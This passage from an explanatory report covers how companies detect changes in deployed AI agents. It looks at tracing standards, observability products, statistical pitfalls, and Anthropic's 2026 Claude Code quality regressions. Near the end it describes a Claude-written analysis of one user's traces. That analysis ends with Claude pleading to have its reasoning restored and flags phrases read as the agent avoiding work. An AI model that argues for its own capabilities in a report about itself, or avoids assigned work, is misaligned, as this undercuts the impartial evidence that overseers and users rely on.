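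Other providers are also removing the temperature setting. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a customer sets it to anything but the default, and the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 removes it for every model. Google deprecated it in July 2026. The calculation above suggests that border inputs lose most of their value without this setting.

Hidden reasoning is a further problem for one-token tests, which work because the model generates the token directly after a known prompt. A reasoning model first generates a long text that differs between runs, so its first visible token depends on text that the customer can't control and may not be able to see. Customers can switch reasoning off in some models, but not in GPT-6 Astra.

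Model equality testing still works because it needs only text, but reasoning makes it more expensive. Suppose a model writes 1,000 hidden tokens before each 50-token reply. At $10 per million output tokens, the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, the output for a check that uses 250 replies would cost about $2.60. Running the check weekly would cost about $137 a year, which most companies could afford, but running it hourly would cost about $23,000.

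The amount of reasoning can reveal a change even when its content is hidden. One of Google's APIs reports the number of reasoning tokens with each reply, so the shop could notice if a new default made the model reason half as much. It would also have to watch for changes in how the API reports that number. In December 2025, Google renamed the field from `total_reasoning_tokens` to `total_thought_tokens`, and a dashboard still using the old name could have shown a sudden fall to zero.

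### What a detected change means for the agent

A positive result shows that the replies to the test prompts now come from a different distribution, but not why. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues deliberately treat new weights, a new system prompt and a new type of graphics chip alike, since any of them could affect a customer's application.

An alarm is also weak evidence that the agent's work has changed, because tracking probabilities can detect a single step of additional training, which might leave every refund decision the same. The shop should treat an alarm from this cheap test as a reason to pay for a run of its probe set and compare the results with its baseline.

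A test of tool choice would be closer to what an agent does. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes sending a model a fixed set of situations, recording which tool it picks in each, and comparing how often it picks each tool across two sets of results. For one situation, the distance is the sum of the squared differences between the tools' shares. Suppose the model used to respond to a customer's report of a cracked kettle by calling `look_up_order` first 95% of the time and `fetch_policy` 5% of the time, and the shares are now 80% and 20%. The distance is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, and the shop would need about 72 requests in each period to detect the change. This method doesn't need logprobs or a low temperature. But a different first call may be harmless, and the test would miss a change that appears only at the agent's tenth step.

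A negative result also applies only to the prompts in the test. A test that used only text would probably have missed OpenAI's correction to image inputs. A new safety classifier might be triggered by a customer's message about a stolen credit card but is unlikely to be triggered by the prompt "x". A fault that affects only long contexts could affect a refund conversation with forty messages but won't appear in a 50-token reply to a short prompt.

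Changes that affect only some requests are especially hard to detect. If a provider sends 5% of requests to a different model, a batch of ten requests has a 60% chance of containing none of them. Model equality testing uses more replies, but the distance it measures is proportional to the square of the affected share, so at 5% it is 1/400 of what it would be if the provider had replaced the model for every request. A provider could also change the model for one group of customers, and tests from an account outside that group would never detect it.

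## What can current observability products measure, and what can they not?

Observability products can measure what an agent costs, how long it takes and how often its calls fail. Some can also grade its work and compare two versions on the same tasks. It is less clear whether they can distinguish a real change from chance. *Advanced Experiment Runs*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, explains how to run each test task several times, but it describes summarising the runs only by averages and most frequent results, without confidence intervals or significance tests.

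### What a standard trace contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a common format for traces, so a company can collect them with one product and analyse them with another. It divides a trace into spans, each recording one operation and its start and end times. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that traditional tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for running an agent. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add spans for creating an agent, running it, calling a model and executing a tool.

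For the cracked kettle, the trace would have one span for the whole run. Inside it would be a span for each model call and for each of the five tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the standard fields for these spans, including the following:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model` | gpt-4 | The model that the shop's software asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | gpt-4-0613 | The model that generated the reply |
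| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 180 | Tokens that the model wrote, including its reasoning |
| `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens` | 50 | Tokens that it used for reasoning |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `process_refund` | The tool that the agent called |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The order number and $48 | What the agent sent to the tool |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | A payment reference | What the tool returned |

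Recording both the requested and returned model names can reveal a redirect. When Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a customer could have noticed if the replies gave the new name and the customer's software stored it. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* only recommends storing the returned name, so some software may leave it out. The returned name also won't reveal a change to the provider's hardware or safety classifiers if the model keeps the same name.

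To find out why an agent changed, the shop needs to know which version of each part was running. The standard fields give only some of this information:

| Part of the agent | What the standard fields cover | What the shop still has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Requested and returned names | Anything the provider changes under the same name |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit and others | Reasoning effort, unless the provider's own fields include it |
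| System prompt | The prompt's name and, if the shop turns this on, its text | The prompt's version |
| Tools | Names, definitions, inputs and results | The version of the software behind each tool |
| Memory | No version field | A dated copy of the notes |
| Judge | The name of the measure, the score and the explanation | The judge's model and prompt |
| Whole agent | A version number that the shop chooses | A rule for when to change the number |

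The version number for the whole agent is useful if the shop's software increases it automatically whenever somebody edits the prompt, tools or settings. It will not change when the payment company renames a field or the agent writes itself a new note.

The shop can cover part of this gap by computing a short code, called a hash, from the full text of the prompt and tool definitions, and storing it with every trace. Any edit changes the hash, so the shop can see when the text changed without storing the text itself.

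Memory is harder to track. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry, lists memory operations among those that newer conventions cover. A trace could therefore show when the agent read or wrote a note, but to rebuild the memory as it stood in March, the shop would still need a saved copy or a complete record of writes since launch.

### A standard that is still changing

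OpenTelemetry has not finished these conventions. In June 2026, release 1.42.0 moved them to a separate repository (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). Wang reports that on 21 August the new repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release. The summaries of Datadog's later newsletters, up to October, mention no stable version, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

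Changes to the OpenTelemetry standard can look like changes in the agent. For example, OpenTelemetry has replaced the field `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` with `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`, and a chart that still reads the old field will fall to zero. The same could happen to a chart of Google's reasoning tokens, because Google renamed that count.

A change in what a field counts is harder to notice. Under the current conventions, the input token count should include cached tokens, the parts of the prompt that the provider has already processed and stored. Suppose the shop's software used to leave them out, and each model call has 500 new tokens and 1,500 cached ones. After an update that counts them, the dashboard would show input rising from 500 tokens to 2,000, although the prompt is the same.

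To limit such surprises, OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing collecting software to keep their old format unless a customer opts in to the new one. Customers may still not know which format they are using. Groves (2026), a Datadog engineer, describes teams that believe they send data in the version 1.37 format but send older or non-standard fields. The shop should therefore store the version of its collecting software along with the version of its agent.

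### Four levels of capability

Products that "monitor agent behaviour" can do very different things. It helps to separate four levels:

| Level | Example from the refund agent | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Operational measures: cost, speed and errors | The average run takes nine seconds instead of six | A run that skips the identity check looks faster and cheaper |
| Sampled quality scores | A judge passes 84% of runs instead of 88% | The judge or the requests may have changed |
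| Patterns of work | The agent asks for a photograph in 30% of runs instead of 5% | More customers may be reporting damage |
| A justified statement that the agent changed | On the same requests, the agent asks for a photograph more often than chance would explain | The change may be harmless |

To justify a statement about whether an agent's behaviour has changed, the product has to compare the agent on the same requests or adjust for differences between the requests. It also has to allow for run-to-run variation and check that the judge and the data-collection software stayed the same.

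Suppose the shop runs 600 recorded requests through both the old and new versions of its agent in a test environment. The old version skips the identity check twice and the new one skips it 24 times. The product could report that the rate of skipped checks rose by 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 5.3. If it also stored both versions' configurations, it could show that the only recorded difference was Tuesday's prompt edit.

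Cost data can justify a claim that an agent has changed as well as any quality score can. If two versions of an agent handle the same requests and the new one uses 40% more tokens, with a narrow interval around that estimate, the agent has clearly changed. The same rise in live traffic would be ambiguous, because customers may have started sending longer messages. Cost in dollars can also rise just because the provider has raised its prices.

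### How Datadog and Grafana Labs compare versions

Datadog and Grafana Labs, two general monitoring companies, both offer tools that test a new version of an agent before release. This comparison doesn't cover New Relic, agent-specific tools such as LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize and Braintrust, or the platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so its findings may not apply to them. It also doesn't cover how each product sets its alerts.

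| Question | Datadog, as of June 2026 | Grafana Labs, public preview |
|---|---|---|
| What configuration does it record? | Prompt versions, and any settings that the team enters | The version of the test suite and the evaluator's settings, among others |
| Does it compare versions on the same tasks? | Yes, with versioned sets of tasks | Yes, and it leaves out cases whose inputs or expected results differ |
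| Does it support repeated runs? | Yes, but the default is one run of each task | Yes |
| How does it show a result? | As an average, a share or the most frequent label; interval or test not documented | As a difference from a chosen baseline |
| What if the judge changes? | The team can attach a tag with the judge's version | It warns that the evaluator's settings differ |

A feature marked "not documented" may still exist. The Datadog entry is based on Datadog's *Analyze Your Experiments Results* and its guide to repeated runs. Datadog's *Prompt Management* also mentions an A/B test of prompt versions, which has its own guide.

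Datadog runs each task once by default, so scores can differ widely by chance. Suppose the shop has 50 test tasks and its agent's results vary within tasks as much as Devstral-2's did. If the shop tests an unchanged agent twice, the two scores will differ by about ten percentage points or more one time in 20. If each test runs every task five times, they will differ by about four points or more equally often.

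Datadog also lets users compare individual runs from different experiments, such as run 1 of one and run 4 of another, to look at variability between runs. If the two experiments tested different versions of the agent, this comparison mixes the effect of the new version with chance. Five runs of each version also give 25 possible pairs, so trying several will usually turn up one that favours the new version. Comparing runs of the same version would better show the shop how much chance contributes.

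### How a summary can hide a change

The type of measure a team chooses can determine whether a change shows up. For labels such as "checked" and "skipped", Datadog finds the most frequent label across the runs of each task, then reports the most frequent of those labels across all tasks.

Suppose the refund agent used to check the customer's identity almost every time, and an update makes it skip the check in 40% of runs on every task. The shop runs 100 tasks five times each. On average, the agent will skip the check in at least three of the five runs for about 32 tasks, making "skipped" the most frequent label for those tasks. The most frequent label for the other 68 will be "checked", so the summary will show "checked" both before and after the update.

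The shop can avoid this by recording 1 for a completed check and 0 for a skipped one. Datadog averages numerical scores, so the summary would fall from almost 1 to about 0.6.

The order in which a product lists results can also mislead. When users open a test case in Grafana Labs' tool, it shows the criteria on which the agent got worse before those on which it improved. This helps an engineer find faults quickly, but some of these declines will be due to chance. If an agent varied between runs as much as Devstral-2, about six in every 100 tasks would pass in one run and fail in the next without any change to the agent, and about six would do the opposite. An engineer who read only the declines would see about six apparent faults and might start looking for a cause.

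Grafana Labs' tool helps prevent other false comparisons. If someone rewrites some of the test cases, the tool calculates the difference between runs from the cases that still match, so easier questions don't make the agent look better. It also warns users who compare a simulation with a run of the real agent. Grafana Labs' *Experiments* says the feature is still in preview and that updates may break existing uses.

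A team can add the missing interval itself, because the results for each task are available. Suppose the shop runs 100 tasks five times with each version, and the average success rate falls from 86% to 81%:

1. For each task, the shop subtracts the old version's success rate from the new one's.
2. It calculates the average of these 100 differences, which is −5 percentage points, and their standard deviation, which is, say, 20 points.
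3. It divides 20 by the square root of 100 to get a standard error of 2 points.
4. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives an interval for the fall of about 1 to 9 points.

The fall is probably real, but the shop doesn't yet know whether it is trivial or serious. The dashboard would show only 86% and 81%.

### Comparing versions with real customers

Once a new version is live, a product may compare it with the old one using only operational measures. Datadog's *Prompt Tracking* describes comparing prompt versions by number of calls, response time, tokens and cost. The feature also shows the exact differences between two prompts and finds the traces that used each one, which is very helpful for an investigation. But a prompt that led the refund agent to skip `verify_identity` would look better on the operational measures.

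Dynatrace, another monitoring company, tracks model versions, settings and the data set used. It also advertises A/B tests that show different versions of a model to different segments of users. A difference in results is evidence of a difference between the versions only if users are assigned to the segments at random.

### What "drift detection" can mean

APMdigest's *Datadog Platform Adds Monitoring and Troubleshooting of Generative AI Applications*, an announcement of new features, says that the platform detects "model drift" by clustering prompts and responses and tracking the clusters over time. By that description, the feature measures patterns in the text and could show that one group of responses is growing. The announcement does not mention a test of whether such a change could be due to chance, or a way to separate changes in the agent from changes in the requests.

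Clusters of prompts reflect what customers ask for, so they can change while the agent stays the same. Clusters of responses usually change with them. Suppose the refund agent pays 90% of simple claims and 40% of disputed ones, and refers the rest to staff. If disputed claims rise from 20% to 50% of requests, the share of claims it pays falls from 80% to 65%. The population stability index for the two kinds of response is then 0.12, which analysts usually call a moderate change, even though the agent treats each kind of claim as before.

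The shop could learn more from the same clusters by comparing responses within each group of prompts. If the agent paid a smaller share of simple claims than before, that would suggest its behaviour had changed, unless the simple claims themselves were different.

Charts of tool use also show patterns in an agent's work. Datadog's guide to results includes a chart of how often an agent calls a particular tool that its team expects it to use. The chart uses data from experiments, where the tasks can be the same each time. This avoids the problem of changing requests, but a team still has to work out whether a difference between experiments is larger than chance would produce.

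A company can test a claim of drift detection before it relies on the feature:

1. It runs an unchanged agent on ordinary requests for several periods and counts the alarms. All of them are false.
2. It changes the mix of requests and leaves the agent alone. Any alarm that blames the agent is false.
3. In a test environment, it makes a known change, such as removing the instruction to check identities.
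4. It records whether the product raises an alarm, how many runs this takes, and whether the explanation is correct.

A trial needs many periods to show that false alarms are rare. If the product raises no alarm in 20 independent periods, the company can only be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 14%. To lower that bound to 5%, it would need about 60 periods without an alarm. Comparing random groups of old traces is faster but misses the variation from week to week.

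### What practitioners told NIST

Three workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST in April and May 2025 suggest that practitioners also lack a shared way to judge these products. About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies took part. The researchers also collected 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' remarks by theme, and the researchers did the same with excerpts from the papers.

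Attendees described a lack of standards for monitoring, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Another called the measurement of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". These anonymous remarks show that some practitioners see a problem, but not how many companies ignore uncertainty or monitor for drift. Rao and colleagues did not test any products, and the workshops took place more than a year before the versions of the Datadog guides described above.

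Products are strongest on operational measures, and one attendee's remark helps explain why. The attendee said that use cases define their measures differently, which made it hard to build simple monitoring features for a shared platform. Every agent has a cost and a response time, so a vendor can offer those charts to all its customers. But a rule about identity checks before refunds is useful only to businesses like the shop, which have to write it themselves.

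The metrics a product displays can influence what companies pay attention to. Attendees mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easiest to get. A team whose dashboard has 20 charts of speed and cost, but none of skipped identity checks, may come to treat speed and cost as the agent's behaviour.

Rao and colleagues report that drift is hard to detect partly because correct answers may arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. In the refund shop, the dashboard may count a run as a success weeks before a customer reports that the payment went to the wrong person. The shop would have to correct old figures as reports came in, and the latest weeks would always look better than they were.

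Some effects also take a long time to appear, so a company has to collect comparable data for months. One reviewed paper describes an early check that doesn't need correct answers and looks only at whether the data has changed since before deployment. Like clusters of prompts, this would show that customers are sending different requests but not whether the agent handles them correctly.

An attendee also asked how linking monitoring more closely to repairs affects the search for drift. If the shop edits its prompt after every alarm, each version may run for only a few days. The shop would then have too few runs of any version for a reliable comparison, and several small edits could add up to a large change in the agent. A fixed baseline from launch would help, because the shop could compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one.

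### Sampling

The shop may not store a trace of every run, and its rule for choosing which to keep affects every later comparison. OpenTelemetry recommends providing certain fields, including the requested model and the type of operation, when a span starts, because software may use them to decide what to keep. Nobody knows at that point which model will answer or whether the run will succeed.

Choosing at random, when each run starts, whether to keep its trace gives an unbiased sample, but the sample may be too small for rare events. If the shop keeps traces for 1% of its 100,000 monthly refunds, it has 1,000 traces, less than half the number it needs in each period to detect a tripling of skipped identity checks. The shop could apply its identity-check rule to every run before discarding traces, and keep the daily counts.

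Other systems decide whether to store a trace after the run ends, so they can keep every failure. This is useful for repairs but makes the stored traces unrepresentative. Suppose 2% of the 100,000 runs fail, and the shop keeps every failure and 1% of the successes. It stores 2,000 failures and 980 successes, so 67% of its stored traces are failures. To recover the true rate of 2%, it has to count each stored success 100 times. If the shop raises the share of successes it keeps from 1% to 5%, failures will drop to 29% of stored traces even if the agent hasn't improved.

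### Keeping old traces

A company needs to keep old traces if it wants to regrade them with a new judge or measure something it didn't think of at first. sysdesign-wiki's *Bits AI SRE evaluation platform* (2026), a third-party summary of a Datadog post, reports that Datadog's early test cases for an agent that investigates software faults were too narrow, because they left out the irrelevant signals that surround a real fault. Datadog could rebuild those cases only where the original data had not yet expired.

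According to the summary, the number of test cases fell by about 35% and the agent's pass rate by about 11%, but the new tests better predicted its performance in real use. On a dashboard that didn't mark when the tests changed, the lower pass rate could have looked like a decline in the agent's performance.

The refund shop could keep a random sample of each month's traces instead of all of them. A 30,000-token trace is about 120 kilobytes of plain text, so 5,000 of them would need only about 600 megabytes. Storage space is usually less of a problem than whether the shop is allowed to keep its customers' messages for that long.

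### Privacy

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, companies have to turn on the recording of prompts and replies. OpenTelemetry warns that these fields are likely to contain personal data, and that tool inputs and results may be sensitive too. Leaving them out protects customers but limits which changes the shop can detect:

| Change in the refund agent | Can the shop see it without the content? |
|---|---|
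| It uses twice as many tokens | Yes |
| It never calls `verify_identity` | Yes, from the names of the tools |
| It fills in the customer's identity details from the order record | No |
| It misapplies the returns policy | No |
| Its messages become curt | No |

If a company doesn't store an agent's replies, a judge can't grade them later, so the company is left mostly with operational measures and some patterns in how the agent works. One compromise is to have the judge grade each run immediately and store only the grade, but the company then needs a new baseline whenever it replaces the judge.

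Removing names from logs does not fully protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research that found the timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help a third party identify its user. They also found that companies may be unable to share logs because the law requires users' consent or contracts with business customers forbid sharing.

### Records held by different companies

The refund shop's agent depends on a model provider, an identity service and a payment company, each of which keeps its own records. If a refund takes ten seconds longer than usual, the shop may see only that the payment company replied late, and the explanation could be in logs the shop has no right to read.

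Even within one company, no single collection point records the whole run. Many businesses send their model requests through a gateway, a program that forwards them to different providers and records them. Wang points out that a gateway misses anything that does not pass through it, such as planning and tool calls inside the company's own software. If the shop's identity check runs locally and its gateway records only model calls and payments, the trace will show a refund with no identity check before it. A rule that searches for missing checks would then report a violation for every refund, even though the check ran.

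The opposite error is also possible. If the shop's staff start handling some refunds with an AI service on their personal accounts, those cases will be missing from the records. If they do this mainly with difficult cases, the official agent's success rate will rise. An attendee at one of Rao and colleagues' workshops described such unofficial use as a real obstacle.

### Cost

Li's estimate implies a price of about 8 cents to grade a long trace, so grading all 100,000 monthly refunds would cost about $8,000 a month. Grading 1,000 a week would cost about $80, which is one reason to rely on samples. Attendees told Rao and colleagues that the expense was a particular problem for long agent tasks, and that it might lead some organisations to avoid monitoring altogether.

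Repeated test runs can cost more than grading. Testing one new version five times on each of 100 tasks would cost $2,500–7,500, at the $5–15 per run that Bhardwaj estimates for a complex agent. A company that releases a new prompt every week may therefore choose one run per task, even though the result could easily be due to chance. It could save repeated runs for changes that a cheaper check has flagged, or for tasks where a mistake would be expensive.

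Companies also need people who can interpret the results. One attendee warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". The refund shop, for example, could treat a flat success rate as proof that nothing has changed, even though its dashboard has no chart of identity checks and its test has only 50 tasks.

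## What happened when deployed agents did change?

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, that lowered the quality of its work. Users complained soon after the first change, but Anthropic initially could not reproduce the problems. It published an explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

That explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes all three problems to the harness and reports that the API was unaffected. A customer who tested the model with the methods described earlier would therefore have found no change, and traces would have shown the usual model names.

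### Less reasoning by default

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and explained why in a message in the product.

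Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

Anthropic's tests had detected this decline. They had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic had judged the trade worthwhile. It misjudged the minimum effect of interest, since the loss mattered more to users than it expected.

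### Deleted reasoning

The next problem was a programming error:

1. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit.
2. Anthropic's servers cache the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. If the user is inactive for long enough, the cached copy expires.
3. On 26 March, Anthropic released code that was supposed to save money by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.
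4. Because of the error, Claude Code repeated the deletion on every later turn of that session and kept only the latest block of reasoning.

The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive, and said it made odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

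Cost data might have revealed this fault earlier than quality scores. A chart of uncached tokens per turn, with separate lines for sessions that had and had not been idle for an hour, would probably have shown a jump on 26 March in only one line.

### The brevity instruction

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Before its release, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

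While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The evidence against this instruction is weaker than the evidence against the deletion error. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its size or a confidence interval, or say whether 3% means percentage points. A three-point drop can take thousands of runs to confirm, and testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance. The same result in two models makes chance less likely. Anthropic also didn't need strong evidence, because removing one sentence had little downside.

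### Why the reports looked like noise

The three changes began and ended at different times and affected different people:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort and deleted reasoning | The same users, and anyone who returned to one of these models after an hour |
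| 7–9 April | Deleted reasoning | Only people who returned after an hour |
| 10–15 April | None of the three | Nobody |
| 16–19 April | Brevity instruction | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

On 8 April, a user who resumed a morning session after lunch could have found the agent much worse than in February, while a colleague who always started new sessions might have found it had just improved. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

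An average over all sessions would have hidden most of the deletion error. Suppose the error affected 10% of sessions and lowered their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate would fall by only two percentage points, and detecting that would take about 6,500 sessions before the change and 6,500 after. Comparing only sessions of the affected type would take about 80 before and 80 after, but an analyst would have to know that idle time determined which sessions were affected.

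The effect of the brevity instruction was also hard to isolate, because users who switched to Opus 4.7 on 16 April got a new model and a new prompt on the same day. Comparing their traces from before and after the switch would have mixed the two effects.

Anthropic's employees didn't notice the deletion error partly because many of them used a different version of Claude Code, meant for testing new features. An internal experiment with how the software queues messages made the error harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

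An ordinary evaluation would probably never have triggered the error, even with ten times as many tasks. The error occurred only after a pause of more than an hour, and evaluations usually run each task without a break.

Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the problems by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples. It now plans to have more employees use the exact public version, test every prompt change on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and introduce riskier changes gradually.

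The delay hurt Anthropic's relationship with its users. Fortune (2026) reports that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, welcomed the explanation but noted that it did not appear until days after the final fix. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who objected to Anthropic changing the system prompt without notice after publishing benchmark results that used an older one. The objection is reasonable because a benchmark result describes a model and harness together.

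### One engineer's logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from Ben Vanik, an engineer who had kept his Claude Code traces. According to TechRadar, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD, filed a public complaint based on an analysis of those traces and wrote that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

Vanik published the analysis under his username, as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April 2026. The agent appeared to read much less code before changing it:

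| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files it had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even if edits within a session were so similar that the effective sample size was only a twentieth of the actual one, the rise in unread edits from 6.2% to 33.7% would be more than seven standard errors.

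Vanik blamed a reduction in the model's reasoning. Between 5 and 12 March, Claude Code gradually stopped including the text of that reasoning in his logs. He estimated the text's length from the length of the signature, a code stored with each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, and was about 600 after 12 March.

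### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News around 6 April, under the name bcherny, that the March change only hid the reasoning from users and did not reduce it. He also named two earlier changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. The other change was medium effort, which he dates to 3 March and Anthropic's later post dates to 4 March.

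Cherny's reply weakens the claim that Anthropic hid a cut in reasoning while making it. But it also supports part of Vanik's analysis, because adaptive thinking could have reduced reasoning in February. Cherny did not mention the deletion error, which by then had been active for 11 days. Anthropic fixed it four days later.

Another user in the discussion sent identifiers for five bad conversations. After reading them, Cherny reported that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default effort setting as the cause. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the team investigated.

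Traces were useful here because the recorded setting ruled out one explanation and the individual turns suggested another. But the user had selected conversations that went wrong, and reported similarly poor results after turning adaptive thinking off. Anthropic's 23 April post does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

### Do the logs support Vanik's explanation?

Most of the decline came too early for Anthropic's three changes to explain it. About four-fifths of the fall in reads per edit happened between the first two periods in Vanik's table. His weekly figures had dropped to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The deletion error overlaps with only the last week of his logs, and the brevity instruction came later.

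Vanik, posting as "noxa" under bcherny's reply, also writes that he had set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. If those settings applied throughout March, the lower default did not affect him either. Anthropic's post therefore does not confirm his analysis, although both describe a decline in the same product that spring.

The baseline is also weak. Vanik lost his January logs, which contained much of his work. Judging by his figures, the two weeks he calls the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two periods. Reads per edit also varied within those two weeks, from 21.8 in the three days to 1 February to 6.3 and then 5.2 in the following weeks. But the high early figure makes little difference to the result, because the later figure of 2.0 is still 62% below 5.2, compared with 70% below the figure for the whole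 good period.

A new model, Opus 4.6, came out during the same two weeks. Christie (2026), in *Claude Code EAP Report*, compared it with Opus 4.5 across 2,837 of his own Claude Code tasks. Opus 4.6 made 44% more tool calls per task and wrote 2.5 times as many tokens. Of 529 statistical tests, 21 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, far more than chance would normally produce. His tasks may also have changed, but the study makes Opus 4.6 a plausible cause of at least some of the February shift in Vanik's logs.

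Vanik's work also changed. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, he ran between five and ten or more at a time across ten projects, with agents starting other agents. Writing new code may require less reading than repairing old code, and a main agent that delegates its reading will make fewer reads itself. Comparing each project with its own baseline would have removed part of this effect, as reweighting does for a change in task mix.

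Vanik also reports that API requests rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, and attributes much of the increase to wasted work by a worse agent. The February figure is probably incomplete, because his percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to 12 February alone, more than ten times the number of requests he counts for the whole month.

The estimates of reasoning length have a similar weakness. All the pairs that Vanik used to check the signature came from blocks with visible text, so they can't show whether the relationship still held once Claude Code stopped including that text. Cherny's reply also suggests that the visible text was a summary. If so, the signature predicted the length of the summary well, but that may not have tracked the length of the full reasoning.

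Vanik suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. His main evidence was that the difference between hours of the day had grown, with the highest hourly median rising from 2.6 times the lowest before 8 March to 8.8 times afterwards. But the highest value in the later period came from an hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the later ratio is also 2.6.

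Vanik's most striking figure came from a script that searched for phrases he saw as signs that the agent was avoiding work, such as "should I continue?" and "known limitation". It found 173 cases in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. However, he added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the list was bound to match the period in which he wrote it. The zero from before the script existed would also mean little unless he ran the final list on the older sessions, which he does not describe doing.

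A fair test would choose the phrases from a random half of the sessions and count them in the other half, for both periods. Once the list is set, it could be useful for monitoring. Vanik suggested that Anthropic track these corrections across all its users as an early warning.

Claude wrote the report, so the product under investigation also selected and interpreted the evidence. It ends with a plea from Claude to give back its ability to think, though Claude acknowledges elsewhere that it can't tell from the inside how deeply it is reasoning. The report's counts are also inconsistent. It states a total of 173 cases of suspicious phrases, but its five categories add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176.

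The logs show that the traces in Vanik's projects changed by far more than chance would explain, beginning in February, and that he had to intervene more often. They cannot show how much of this came from the new model, adaptive thinking, other changes by Anthropic or his own expansion. If he had run a fixed set of his February tasks each week with the same settings, he would have been able to separate the effects of his changes from those of Anthropic's.

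Vanik could examine the decline only because he had kept traces that many users had lost. In the same discussion, he warned that Claude Code deletes old logs by default and advised others to keep them for a year.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in August 2025, when faults in the software that runs its models made their answers worse. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* reproduces the company's first notice about Opus 4.1, which said that some requests received less intelligent answers, malformed replies or faulty tool calls for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. An update to the serving software caused the problem, and Anthropic reversed the update. Opus 4 was also affected.

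Willison, a software developer, thought the case notable because complaints that a model has got worse are often unfounded. This time the complaints were justified, even though the model names had not changed.

In September 2025, Anthropic published a fuller account describing three overlapping faults. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. At the initial rate, the fault would have lowered the overall success rate by less than one percentage point, even if every misdirected request had failed.

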